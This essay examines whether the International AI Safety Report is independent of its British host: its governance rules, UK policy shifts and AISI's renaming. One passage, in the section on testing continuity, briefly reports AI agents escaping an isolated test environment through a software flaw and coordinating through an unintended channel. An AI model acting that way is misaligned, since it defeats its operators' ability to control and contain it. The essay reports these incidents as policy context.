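# The independence of the International AI Safety Report from its British government host

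## What the Report is and what independence would mean

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what advanced artificial intelligence can do, what risks it poses, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The British government commissioned it, and some of the staff who run it work in the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of that government. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, which came out in February 2026.

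Since the series began in November 2023, Britain has changed governments, and its AI policy has shifted from safety toward growth and national security. A Report that depends on British money and officials could have shifted its focus in the same way.

### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's closing statement, records that twenty-nine countries, including Britain, and the European Union agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Although this mandate was international, Britain alone commissioned Bengio. It announced this in the same statement and said it would set up a Secretariat to support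 him. The commissioning ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the UK government's summary of the summit.

On 1 February 2024 the government published the principles and procedures for the work and dropped the working title "State of the Science". An interim version followed on 17 May 2024, ahead of a summit in Seoul, as the trade association techUK noted in *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition appeared under the present name on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit that February.

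A year then proved too long to wait between editions, so *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) introduced "Key Updates", short reports published between full editions. This first update covered new capabilities and came out on 15 October 2025. The second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to a press release from the Chair's office, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025). The same office announced the second full edition on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

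The Report is mainly for policymakers, though the Key Updates are also meant for researchers and the public. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The Report offers them a synthesis of evidence. The writers collect existing studies, judge how far to trust each one, and set out where researchers agree and where they don't. They run no experiments, although the 2026 edition includes forecasts from work with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from work with the OECD. Much AI research never goes through peer review, so the writers cannot rely on journals to separate good studies from bad, and they have a good deal of discretion in doing so themselves.

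The International AI Safety Report does not make policy recommendations. Its second Key Update, for instance, reports that skilled attackers can get past a model's safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts, but it does not recommend that any government require better safeguards.

### Who does what

Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people, most of them at universities and research institutes. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of the 2026 edition. As Chair, Bengio makes the final decisions on the Report's scope, writers and wording.

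The Secretariat consists of staff at AISI and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), they handle administration, collate comments on drafts, coordinate the resulting edits and advise the Chair.

Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations did so. Panel members comment on drafts but cannot approve or block them.

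Outside reviewers include senior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, civil society groups, and AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers act on the reviewers' comments where they think it appropriate.

### Taking independence apart

Both the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the host have vouched for the Report's independence. Bengio wrote in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) that it mattered to him that the British government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and he repeated the remark in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The government went further in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), its web page for the first full edition, where it wrote, "There was no industry or government influence over the content."

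That claim cannot be literally true. On the same page the government credits industry leaders with "valuable input", and government nominees commented on the drafts. The claim presumably means that nobody outside the writing team could dictate the text. This narrower claim is more believable, but it still comes from the party whose influence is in question. It also leaves out most of the six things a sceptic would want to know: who sets the scope, who picks the writers, who controls the wording, who pays, who publishes, and who could end the work.

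Whoever sets the scope decides which risks the Report covers. The governments at Bletchley Park set the outer limit when they asked for a review of frontier AI, and the Chair decides what to include within that limit.

The choice of writers matters because qualified people can read the same evidence differently. Melanie Smallman gives a British example in *The idea that government advisers can separate science and politics is bogus*. In 1998 the government appointed an independent scientific group to study tuberculosis in cattle, and in 2007 the group recommended testing and controls on moving cattle rather than culling badgers. The government's chief scientific adviser then convened a second panel, which recommended culling in the worst-affected areas. Smallman cites the historian Angela Cassidy, who traces the disagreement to different ways of valuing evidence, not to a lack of independence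 in either group. A host that chose the experts could therefore get an answer it liked even if they were all honest.

Control over wording is the most direct power over the Report, since changing one adjective can make a serious risk sound speculative. Funding is a slower form of influence, but a funder who never sees a draft can still shrink the team or delay the next edition.

Publication is a less obvious case. The British state owns the copyright in the interim version, the Key Updates and both full editions, and readers' questions go to an address at DSIT. But the government releases the text under an open licence that lets anyone copy and republish it, so ownership gives little power over an edition once it is out. The power lies in deciding whether and when to release one. The Report has also had its own website, separate from the government's, since the first full edition.

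As for ending the work, the UK government committed in January 2025 to providing the Secretariat until governments agree on "a suitable long-term international home". In the same notice, it announced that Bengio would stay on as Chair for 2025, so it was announcing his term one year at a time.

Editorial independence is the writers' freedom to decide what the Report says without the host's approval. It covers the Report's scope, wording and choice of writers. Institutional independence is the Report's ability to continue without the host's money, staff and goodwill, so it depends on who funds the work and who can end it. Either can exist without the other. If a ministry paid for a review, first read it on publication day, and then declined to fund another, the writers would have had full editorial independence but no institutional independence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change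 (IPCC), the UN-backed body that reviews climate research, is closer to the opposite case. Governments approve its summaries line by line, but no single government could close it down.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) makes a similar distinction in describing a good host. It says the host should be independent, meaning that no government, company or school of thought has captured it, and robust, meaning that political disputes involving the host or its funders do not distort the work. The paper rates a network of government AI safety institutes only "mixed" on independence, because institutes that depend on government money remain open to domestic politics. This judgement, made in August 2024, is about a type of institution, not the Report's text. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's many authors, had also helped to write the Report's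 interim version.

Whether the Report appears independent is a separate matter. A British minister signed or co-signed a foreword to the interim version and to both full editions. In the 2026 edition the minister, Kanishka Narayan, looks forward to AI that delivers "security, opportunity and growth", which is close to a summary of his government's policy. A reader in Beijing or Brasília who saw that might distrust the whole volume, even if no official had touched the chapters. Equally, a separate website and a long international list of contributors would make even a text the government had steered look independent. Appearances are therefore weak evidence about content. They still affect whether the Report succeeds, because it is meant to give many governments a shared understanding, and a government that suspects it is a British document has little reason to rely on it.

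The ban on policy recommendations does not establish the Report's independence either. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes politically neutral advice from politically independent advice. Neutral advice avoids contested value judgements, such as how much money to spend to save a life. Experts form independent advice without constraint or influence from ministers and other political actors. A rule against recommendations helps with neutrality, but it does very little to stop an official from pressuring the people who write a neutral-sounding text.

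### How a host can influence a text without ordering a change

The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* states that scientific advisers should be "free from political interference with their work". This rule covers advisers to the British government, so it applies to an international report only by analogy. It is best suited to obvious interference, such as an official asking for a sentence to be removed, but a host can also interfere in less visible ways.

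A host can influence a report by framing its task. If the host can narrow the scope, every line may be accurate, but awkward subjects will be missing. A host can also influence the assumptions. Birch describes records from autumn 2020 which suggest that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, pressed the country's scientific advisory group for emergencies to make optimistic assumptions about how well the government could control the pandemic. Scientists who accept such an assumption can reason correctly from it and still reach the conclusion ministers hoped for.

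It is hard to tell from the Report's framing, though, whether the host influenced it. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out subjects such as bias and copyright that the 2025 edition included. That change could reflect the host's preference. It could equally be a return to the original brief, because the governments at Bletchley Park asked for a "narrowly defined scope" in 2023, well before British policy changed.

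A host can also have influence through the staff who handle the edits. Anyone who condenses comments from some thirty Panel members has to decide which to group together and which to flag as serious. A civil servant could do this in good faith and still give more weight to points that matter in their own department, without being told to. The Secretariat's members at Mila, who do not work for the British government, are a check on this, as is the Chair, who can overrule anyone. The AISI staff who are exposed to government influence also have expertise that the Report needs. Pouget and colleagues considered their knowledge of the subject a significant help to the project and doubted that the UN could easily match it.

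The last route is anticipation, where a contributor who hopes for another edition might soften a passage before anybody asks, to avoid embarrassing the ministry that pays for this one. Outsiders would find no record of this because the host and the writer never discuss it. Most of the writers hold posts at universities and institutes in several countries and owe British ministers very little. The pressure would fall more heavily on the few people who keep the project going from year to year, because they have the most to lose if the host withdraws.

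### What the evidence has to show

The test is whether the Report drifted, meaning that its content moved toward British policy in ways that new evidence or other ordinary reasons do not explain. One such reason is the UN General Assembly's creation, in August 2025, of a second body in the field, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. An absence of drift would be evidence of independence only if the host and the writers wanted different things. If they agreed, the host would have had no reason to press for changes.

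The best evidence on the Report's independence would be successive drafts and the comments on them, which would show who asked for each change and why the writers agreed. Without these, the case has to rest on less direct evidence. British policy documents show what the host wanted and when it began to want it. The written rules show who held which powers, though not how anyone used them, and contracts and staff lists show how much the Report depends on its host. The Panel's history is evidence of whether other governments limit Britain's influence. Comparing the editions can reveal that the text changed, but seldom why. Evidence of the reasons comes mostly from critics and contributors, many of whom have a stake in the answer. Similar bodies elsewhere suggest which protections the Report lacks but could have had.

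## How British AI policy changed while the Report was being written

When the British government commissioned the Report in November 2023, AI safety had only recently moved to the centre of its policy. Its white paper on AI regulation, published earlier that year, had put more weight on innovation. At a parliamentary hearing, a committee chair asked Viscount Camrose, a minister in the Conservative government of the time, whether the emphasis had since shifted "very much to safety first". Camrose agreed, and said that the white paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. Much of the government's effort had since gone into building AISI and holding the Bletchley Park summit.

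At the time, the government used "safety" broadly in its papers for the summit, to mean preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing.

On 2 February 2024, the day after the Report's principles and procedures came out, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the government's approach to AI too narrowly focused on safety. According to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024), the committee wanted more effort to boost AI's opportunities, alongside action on near-term security and societal risks. The interim Report was still more than three months away, and the Conservatives were in office, so the case for turning toward growth and security was made before the Labour government that acted on it came to power.

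### Labour's promise of legislation and its plan for growth

Labour won the general election of July 2024, about seven weeks after the interim version appeared. In its reply to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding regulation for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, which would have given the institute a basis in law.

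The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that a planned bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That would have made the AISI staff who work on the Report somewhat more independent of ministers.

In January 2025 the government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for using AI to raise economic growth. The first full edition of the Report came out the same month. On 29 January Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. His covering letter opens with the "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" before turning to the Report. Kyle presented the two as compatible, writing that the government's steps on safety and public trust had put Britain in a position to exploit AI's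 potential.

The Action Plan kept a place for AISI. A speaker in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) described one of the plan's recommendations as strengthening the institute "in a way that does not impede growth". But the promise of legislation faded. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". She then cited the Action Plan in saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Under that approach, a medical regulator would check a diagnostic tool, for example, but the model underneath it would get less attention.

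Growth was still prominent in December 2025, two months before the second full edition. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025), the minister said that science, technology and AI would lead the country's future prosperity. Asked about growth, the minister listed new "AI growth zones" in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east of England.

### Paris and the new name

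At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, which other governments had negotiated there. The declaration's title concerns inclusion and sustainability, so the refusal is limited evidence of a retreat from safety. But it does show that Britain was willing to join the United States in breaking with other governments, two weeks after publishing a Report that depends on wide international support.

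Days later the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government presented this as a change of name only. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had.

Kyle wrote that the team's work does not "centre on freedom of speech" or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Other parts of DSIT dealt with those issues. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and the department's AI assurance work, which aims to see that organisations across the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly.

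The statement does not amount to a ban, because an institute can study subjects outside its main focus and can measure whether a model treats two groups differently without deciding what counts as discrimination. Still, staff who read the statement would have had little doubt about which projects ministers valued.

The projects were on "serious AI risks with security implications", and Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and said AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community. The team was new, which is slightly at odds with the claim that only the name had changed. His reasons were that safeguarding national security and protecting citizens from crime were a "driving principle"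 of British policy, and that the economic gains in the Action Plan were impossible unless the government could mitigate AI's risks.

Kyle also told Parliament that, according to the Report's 2025 edition, risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and he called AISI critical to dealing with this. But the same edition covers bias, along with unreliable systems and loss of human control, among the ways AI can malfunction. Less than four weeks after publishing it, the British government had taken up the warning about loss of control and left work on bias to others.

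### A sharp turn, or the same work under another name

Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, thinks much more changed than the name. Her November 2025 paper, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, describes a "sharp turn" in which Britain moved away from AI safety and aligned itself with American priorities. She thinks the refusal in Paris made this visible. Britain then renamed its institute, and in June 2025 the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. She also reports that the two countries unsuccessfully proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links such bodies around the world.

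Her best evidence is a comparison of AISI's public materials before and after the change. The later materials refer to "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts" and omit phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". AISI would have had little need to remove these phrases if it had only renamed its work without changing it.

But she goes further and writes that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks". By AI security she means protecting models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious actors. The AI Security Institute's description of its research in mid-2026 does not fit that claim. Two of its example areas, cyber misuse and safeguards against misuse, are security in her sense, but the institute also describes work on risks that do not require a malicious person. Its list includes alignment, the study of how reliably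 AI systems behave as their makers intend, and control, the study of how people can oversee systems that do not. Its research on autonomy covers whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

The AI Security Institute also lists "human influence", meaning the use of AI to change people's views and reduce their autonomy, and "societal resilience" as AI spreads through critical sectors. In October 2026 it was featuring its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which were published in *Science*. Rachovitsa knew of both areas and thought the new research agenda left them little room. That claim is easier to defend than "only", and a list of topics cannot refute it because it doesn't show how much money or how many staff each topic gets.

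Ministers could also point to continuity in testing. Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that October that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. He gave a fuller account as AI minister on 7 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly acted beyond their operators' intentions. In one case, an agent used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through an unintended channel. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, said that AISI's work "continues" and that its founding purposes included making models more secure and better aligned before release. One of the incidents had happened in AISI's own testing, which at least confirms that the institute was still studying how models behave when left to act alone.

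Rachovitsa has the stronger argument on bias. AISI does not include discrimination among the examples it gives of its research, and it is doubtful that other parts of government made up for the omission. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) described British policy as focused on the benefits of growth, with important steps to reduce some risks, "especially around national security". The committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, found the law on AI harms "patchy and confused" and the risks especially acute for minority groups.

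In 2025 Britain moved work on discrimination and unequal outcomes away from the institute that helps to run the Report, and gave crime and national security more prominence. It kept its research on loss of control, so it did not abandon AI safety.

### The end of DSIT and the events of autumn 2026

DSIT, the ministry that commissioned the Report, no longer exists as a separate department. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government announced DSIT's abolition the same month. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists three successors: the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

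The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) of 22 July gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. On 30 November, the page on AISI's website carrying de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still described AISI as part of DSIT, although Narayan had been answering for it from the Cabinet Office since September.

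The move left AISI less independent than it had been under DSIT. Early in its term, Labour had reportedly planned to put the institute at arm's length from ministers, but it now sat in the department that serves the prime minister. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce there to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the Taskforce's security adviser. She had already held a similar dual role, advising the prime minister on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer.

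The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which now scrutinises the enlarged business department, took up AI safety even though AISI is elsewhere in government. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, calls AISI an "internationally recognised centre of expertise" but stresses that it "is not a regulator". AISI's work has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The MPs warned that this cannot guarantee that AISI gets access to new models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

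The committee counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, compulsory incident reporting and the power to halt a model's deployment. Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI nearly two years after the Action Plan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) had made a similar point the day before in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They considered AISI highly effective, but noted that it cannot legally compel companies to share models and so relies on their goodwill.

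By then ministers were talking about safety much more. On 4 September the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee that the "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" and that the government was keeping every kind of intervention under consideration.

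On 30 November Burnham made human control of AI the centre of his policy. He released a letter in which AISI's directors warned that, if development continued as it was, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. They called this prediction highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. He wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk, and he set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair.

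He did not propose to compel the companies. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) attributes this to his fear that Britain, acting alone, could lose access to technology developed overseas. As of early December 2026, the government was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" but still relied on the companies' goodwill.

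### Motive and opportunity

These policies gave the government reasons to want a different Report. It wanted the public to trust AI enough to adopt it, and a long account of bias, job losses and copyright disputes would not have helped. It had told its own institute that bias was not central. It also needed AI companies to keep sharing their models, so it had some reason to avoid publishing sharp criticism of those companies.

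The British government also had the means to press for changes. AISI staff collate the comments on drafts, and they answered to DSIT ministers while the team prepared every edition so far. Bengio sits on AISI's advisory board, so he deals regularly with the institute's leaders outside the Report, which gives each side a chance to influence the other.

None of this is evidence that anyone used those means. In the statements and letters described here, ministers set out their own priorities and never ask for a change to the Report. When Kyle cited the Report to Parliament, he chose one of its more alarming warnings. Ministers would be unlikely to make such a request publicly, though, so its absence from public statements proves little.

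The interim version came out under the Conservatives, and the first full edition came out before the Paris refusal and the renaming of AISI. Only the two Key Updates and the 2026 edition followed the change in AISI's name and stated priorities. The abolition of DSIT and Burnham's speech came after all of these, so they could affect only future editions or the government's promise to keep supporting the Report until it has another host.

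The British government remained worried about loss of control over AI. Continued warnings about it in the Report would have pleased both ministers and the more worried scientists, so they are weak evidence of who decided the Report's content. Bias is a better test of independence, because the 2025 edition covered it and the government then played it down. The 2026 edition leaves bias out, but that fits the original Bletchley Park brief as well as the government's later priorities.

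## What the written rules give the Chair and the government

Formally, the host's power over the Report depended on the principles and procedures that the UK government published in February 2024. Of the document's 33 clauses, the first 15 cover the Report's aims, principles and timetable, and the rest cover who does what and how to settle disagreements. On its page for the 2025 edition, the government describes the principles and procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel".

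### The Chair's powers

Clause 17 gives the Chair the final say over scope, writers and wording. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, a group of established researchers who guide the writers (clause 19).

The Panel, which can only advise, must meet at least twice during the work on each report, with the Chair presiding (clauses 22 to 24). If its members cannot agree on a passage, the Chair decides.

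These rules give the report strong protection against governments, including Britain's, but that protection depends on one person, the Chair, being independent. A Chair who wanted to please the British government could soften a chapter, and no clause would let the writers or the Panel stop it.

The rules are also much less helpful on institutional independence. They don't cover who pays, who could cancel an edition, or how a Chair is appointed or removed. The government could have let Bengio's term for 2025 lapse without breaking any of the 33 clauses.

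### What the host gets

Clause 21, on copyright, is the only clause that gives the British state anything by name. Its other influence under the rules comes through the Secretariat. The rules do not specify who employs the Secretariat's staff, and nine of the fourteen staff listed in the 2026 edition worked at AISI.

Under Clause 29, the Secretariat is to meet the Chair regularly and advise the Chair "in all their duties", which include deciding the report's scope and wording. That role is broader than the "outstanding operational support" for which Bengio thanked the government in his foreword to the 2025 edition. The government uses much the same phrase for the Secretariat's work.

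Recruitment shows how advice can matter. The Secretariat administers the hiring of writers and advises the Chair on whom to include (clause 27). The Chair decides, but mostly among people someone has suggested. In practice, Mila seems to have done much of this work. It advertised for writers for the first edition, and according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), a contract notice, the ministry then chose Mila to "identify, source and recruit" experts for the next one. That moved the search for candidates outside the British government, although the ministry was still Mila's client.

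Clause 28 makes the Secretariat responsible for forming and convening the Panel, but the host has little control over who sits on the Panel because each government nominates its own member. The same clause covers the handling of the Panel's comments. The rules do not require the staff to pass on each comment in full, record who asked for which edit, or explain how the writers responded.

Clause 13 gives the Secretariat the task of exploring options for producing reports after 2024. Employees of the government that would have to keep paying for the series therefore helped work out whether and how it could continue.

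The Secretariat also advises on making the Report suitable for a policy audience (clause 30). Much of this advice is presumably about length and plain English. But clause 11 requires neutrality on policy as well as banning recommendations, and it isn't always obvious what neutrality rules out. The interim report's conclusion invoked the precautionary principle (roughly, that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm) and inferred from it an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing AI's risks. The conclusion of the 2025 edition still included the urgent need but no longer invoked the principle.

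Both passages come close to a recommendation, and a strict reader of clause 11 could have struck out either. The change may have been ordinary editing, but it shows how much room the clause leaves for argument. An official who disliked a sentence for political reasons could object that it was too prescriptive, and the Chair might struggle to tell whether the objection was sincere.

Clause 3 calls for a process that is "open and publicly known", but makes this subject to "any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Some exception is reasonable, since a reviewer of a chapter on biological weapons may know things that nobody should publish. But no clause defines this exception or gives anyone the job of ruling on it. A government could ask for confidentiality because its comments were dangerous to release or because they were embarrassing.

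The secrecy also covered civil society groups. AI Forum New Zealand, which commented on the 2025 edition, set up a special sub-committee to write its response because of the work's "confidential nature". Scientific journals also keep drafts private, so this is not suspicious in itself. The problem is that no clause requires anyone to release the comments and the writers' replies once an edition is out.

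### An objection to a sentence on loss of control

The interim version's executive summary lists society losing control over general-purpose AI among the risks that could emerge as capabilities advance, and adds that researchers debate how likely this is. Suppose a government that is courting AI investment objects to this wording and wants the Report to call the risk speculative.

Its nominee can raise the point at a Panel meeting, where the other nominees will hear it, or send it in as a comment on the draft. A written comment goes to the Secretariat, so staff at AISI and Mila see it, but the rules do not oblige them to show it to other governments. The Chair and the Secretariat then look for wording that the whole Panel can accept (clause 31). If they can't find any, the Chair decides (clause 32). The Secretariat coordinates any edit and later sends the Panel a near-final version. A nominee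 who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix (clause 33).

If the Chair keeps the sentence, the nominee can record a dissent, and readers will see both the sentence and the objection. If the Chair softens the sentence, readers will see only the softer version and will have no way of knowing that a government asked for the change. Another nominee who preferred the original could dissent, but would first have to notice the change. A writer who preferred it could not, because clause 33 offers a recorded dissent only to Panel members.

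If the government is Britain's, its nominee has the same rights as any other, although the nominee for the 2025 edition, Chris Johnson, was chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the commissioning ministry. But Britain also has a second route, because someone at AISI could make the same point while advising the Chair under clause 29 or clause 30. The point would then count as the Secretariat's advice and not as a Panel comment, so other governments would not have to be told of it and the dispute procedure would not apply.

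Bengio could refuse in either case, and this is a real safeguard because under the rules no official could overrule him on a sentence. But the rules don't show how often he took the Secretariat's advice, or how many of the original comments he read himself. The reviewers for the 2026 edition included the Panel, 24 senior advisers and nearly 50 companies and civil society groups. With that many reviewers, a Chair would have to rely on someone else's summary of at least some comments.

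### The dissents in print

At least one Panel member has used the dissent procedure. The interim version has a page near the end headed "Differing views", with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he called the general tone "excessively negative". He thought readers might conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the Report's effect on policymakers.

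In the second entry, Seoighe asked for future versions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so these opinions may not have been only his own.

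Bengio deserves credit for including a complaint about the tone of the whole document, but its inclusion is weak evidence of independence from the host. The complaint came from Ireland, and in May 2024 the British government was itself putting safety first and had no obvious reason to want a more cheerful text. The episode therefore did not test whether the Chair would resist the government that employed much of his Secretariat.

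Neither full edition has a differing-views section. A list of acronyms follows the conclusion in the 2025 edition, and the glossary follows it in the 2026 edition. This does not prove that the Panel agreed on everything, because a dissent can also appear in a footnote. The 2025 edition says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but that statement does not identify which government objected to what. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition and had no such section in which to explain why.

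### Contributors' interests

Clause 7 requires reports to be transparent about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing". The writers have taken the requirement on sources seriously. An asterisk in the reference list marks work published by an AI company, and preprints with at least half their authors working for one. A note in the 2025 edition warns that the marking relies only on the affiliations authors give, so it may miss some cases.

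The Report gives its contributors' affiliations. The interim version, for example, records that Paul Christiano served as a senior adviser before he joined the US AI Safety Institute, and Pascale Fung before she joined Meta. But none of the three editions' tables of contents lists a register of interests, in which contributors would declare such things as funding, paid advice or board seats.

Affiliations alone leave out some of the ties that matter most for the Report's independence from Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the Chair's affiliations as the Université de Montréal, Mila and LawZero, his AI safety non-profit, but not his seat on AISI's advisory board. They list one writer, Nicole Wheeler, as employed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, without noting that it is a British public body. Neither fact suggests that anyone behaved badly, and both are easy to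 find, but a register would have saved readers from having to look them up.

AISI hosts the Secretariat, and the interim version also thanks it, among other British organisations, for "support, comments, and feedback". So at least once the institute commented on a draft as well as running the process that handled comments. The acknowledgement does not specify what AISI commented on, which may have been a technical matter that its researchers knew more about than anyone else.

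The organisers guarded more carefully against influence from companies than from governments. Mila's *Call for applications*, which sought writers for the first report, required applicants to be "not employed at commercial companies" and to have links to leading academic programmes or AI civil society organisations. It set no similar condition about government posts or government money. Bengio wrote in the interim version that he had excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion was incomplete, because governments chose their own Panel members and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. Most people in 2024 probably saw industry as the bigger threat to the Report's credibility, and they may have been right.

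### Whether the rules still applied in 2026

The most important clauses may not have formally governed the 2026 edition. Clause 15 limits everything below it to "the first two iterations of the first report", which were the interim version and the 2025 edition. This limit applies to the Chair's final authority, the Panel's advisory role, the Secretariat's duties and the right to a recorded dissent. It does not apply to the principles above clause 15, such as policy neutrality and the disclosure of interests.

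Clause 14 calls for the rules to be reviewed and updated before any further reports are published, but does not say who should do this. The log on the government's page for the rules has only two entries, the original publication on 1 February 2024 and a new list of Panel members on 4 July 2025. By July the page referred to the upcoming "second publication", but it still described the original document as the account of how the Report would work.

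That shows no sign of a revised version. Bengio and colleagues don't mention one either when they describe how they produced the 2026 edition, although the interim version referred readers to the principles and procedures by name. They may have revised the rules privately, but more likely they kept using the old ones by habit, since parts of the old text survive. The 2026 disclaimer gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for the Report and has him overseeing it "from beginning to end", which repeats clause 16 almost word for word. The description of the Panel similarly follows clause 22.

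Practice has since departed from the written rules. Starting with the first Key Update in October 2025, Bengio and colleagues added that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Panel nor the Report endorsed any policy approach. The rules described a broader role, in which the Panel advised on content generally and the Chair tried to bring its members to a consensus. The government's July 2025 list of Panel members also includes a duty for them to promote the Report's findings in their own countries, which is not in any of the rules' 33 clauses. The rules also don't mention the 2026 edition's chapter leads or the two advisers the Chair had during its planning phase.

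Bengio and colleagues also changed the disclaimer. Until October 2025, it stated that the text "does not represent" the views of the Chair, the contributors or the governments that supported it. In the second Key Update, that November, they wrote "does not necessarily represent", and they kept this wording in 2026. The new version is more accurate, since the Chair presumably agrees with much of a report he leads. There is little reason to read the change as a concession to Britain.

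The 2026 edition therefore relies on a different kind of assurance. Under the heading of independence, it states that, under the Chair's leadership, the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". The interim version and the 2025 edition have nearly the same sentence, with "collectively" in place of "jointly". Because the wording hardly changed while British policy did, it cannot help to show whether the government's influence grew.

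The statement that the writers jointly had full discretion also fits awkwardly with clause 17. If the Chair had the last word on every sentence, a writer he overruled did not have full discretion, even jointly. The statement is believable if it means only that nobody outside the team could dictate the text, as is the government's claim that there was no outside influence. But it is the team's description of itself and gives readers no way to check it.

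The statement also covers only content, whereas clause 17 lists scope separately. This matters because Bengio narrowed the scope of the 2026 edition. He writes in his foreword that he did so after "extensive consultation", but he does not name the people he consulted. He had credited the Panel with helping to shape the scope of the interim version, so the governments, including Britain's, may have had a say again. Under clause 17 the decision would still have been his, but by then the clause had expired on its own terms and the government had published no replacement.

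## Who pays for the Report and who employs its staff

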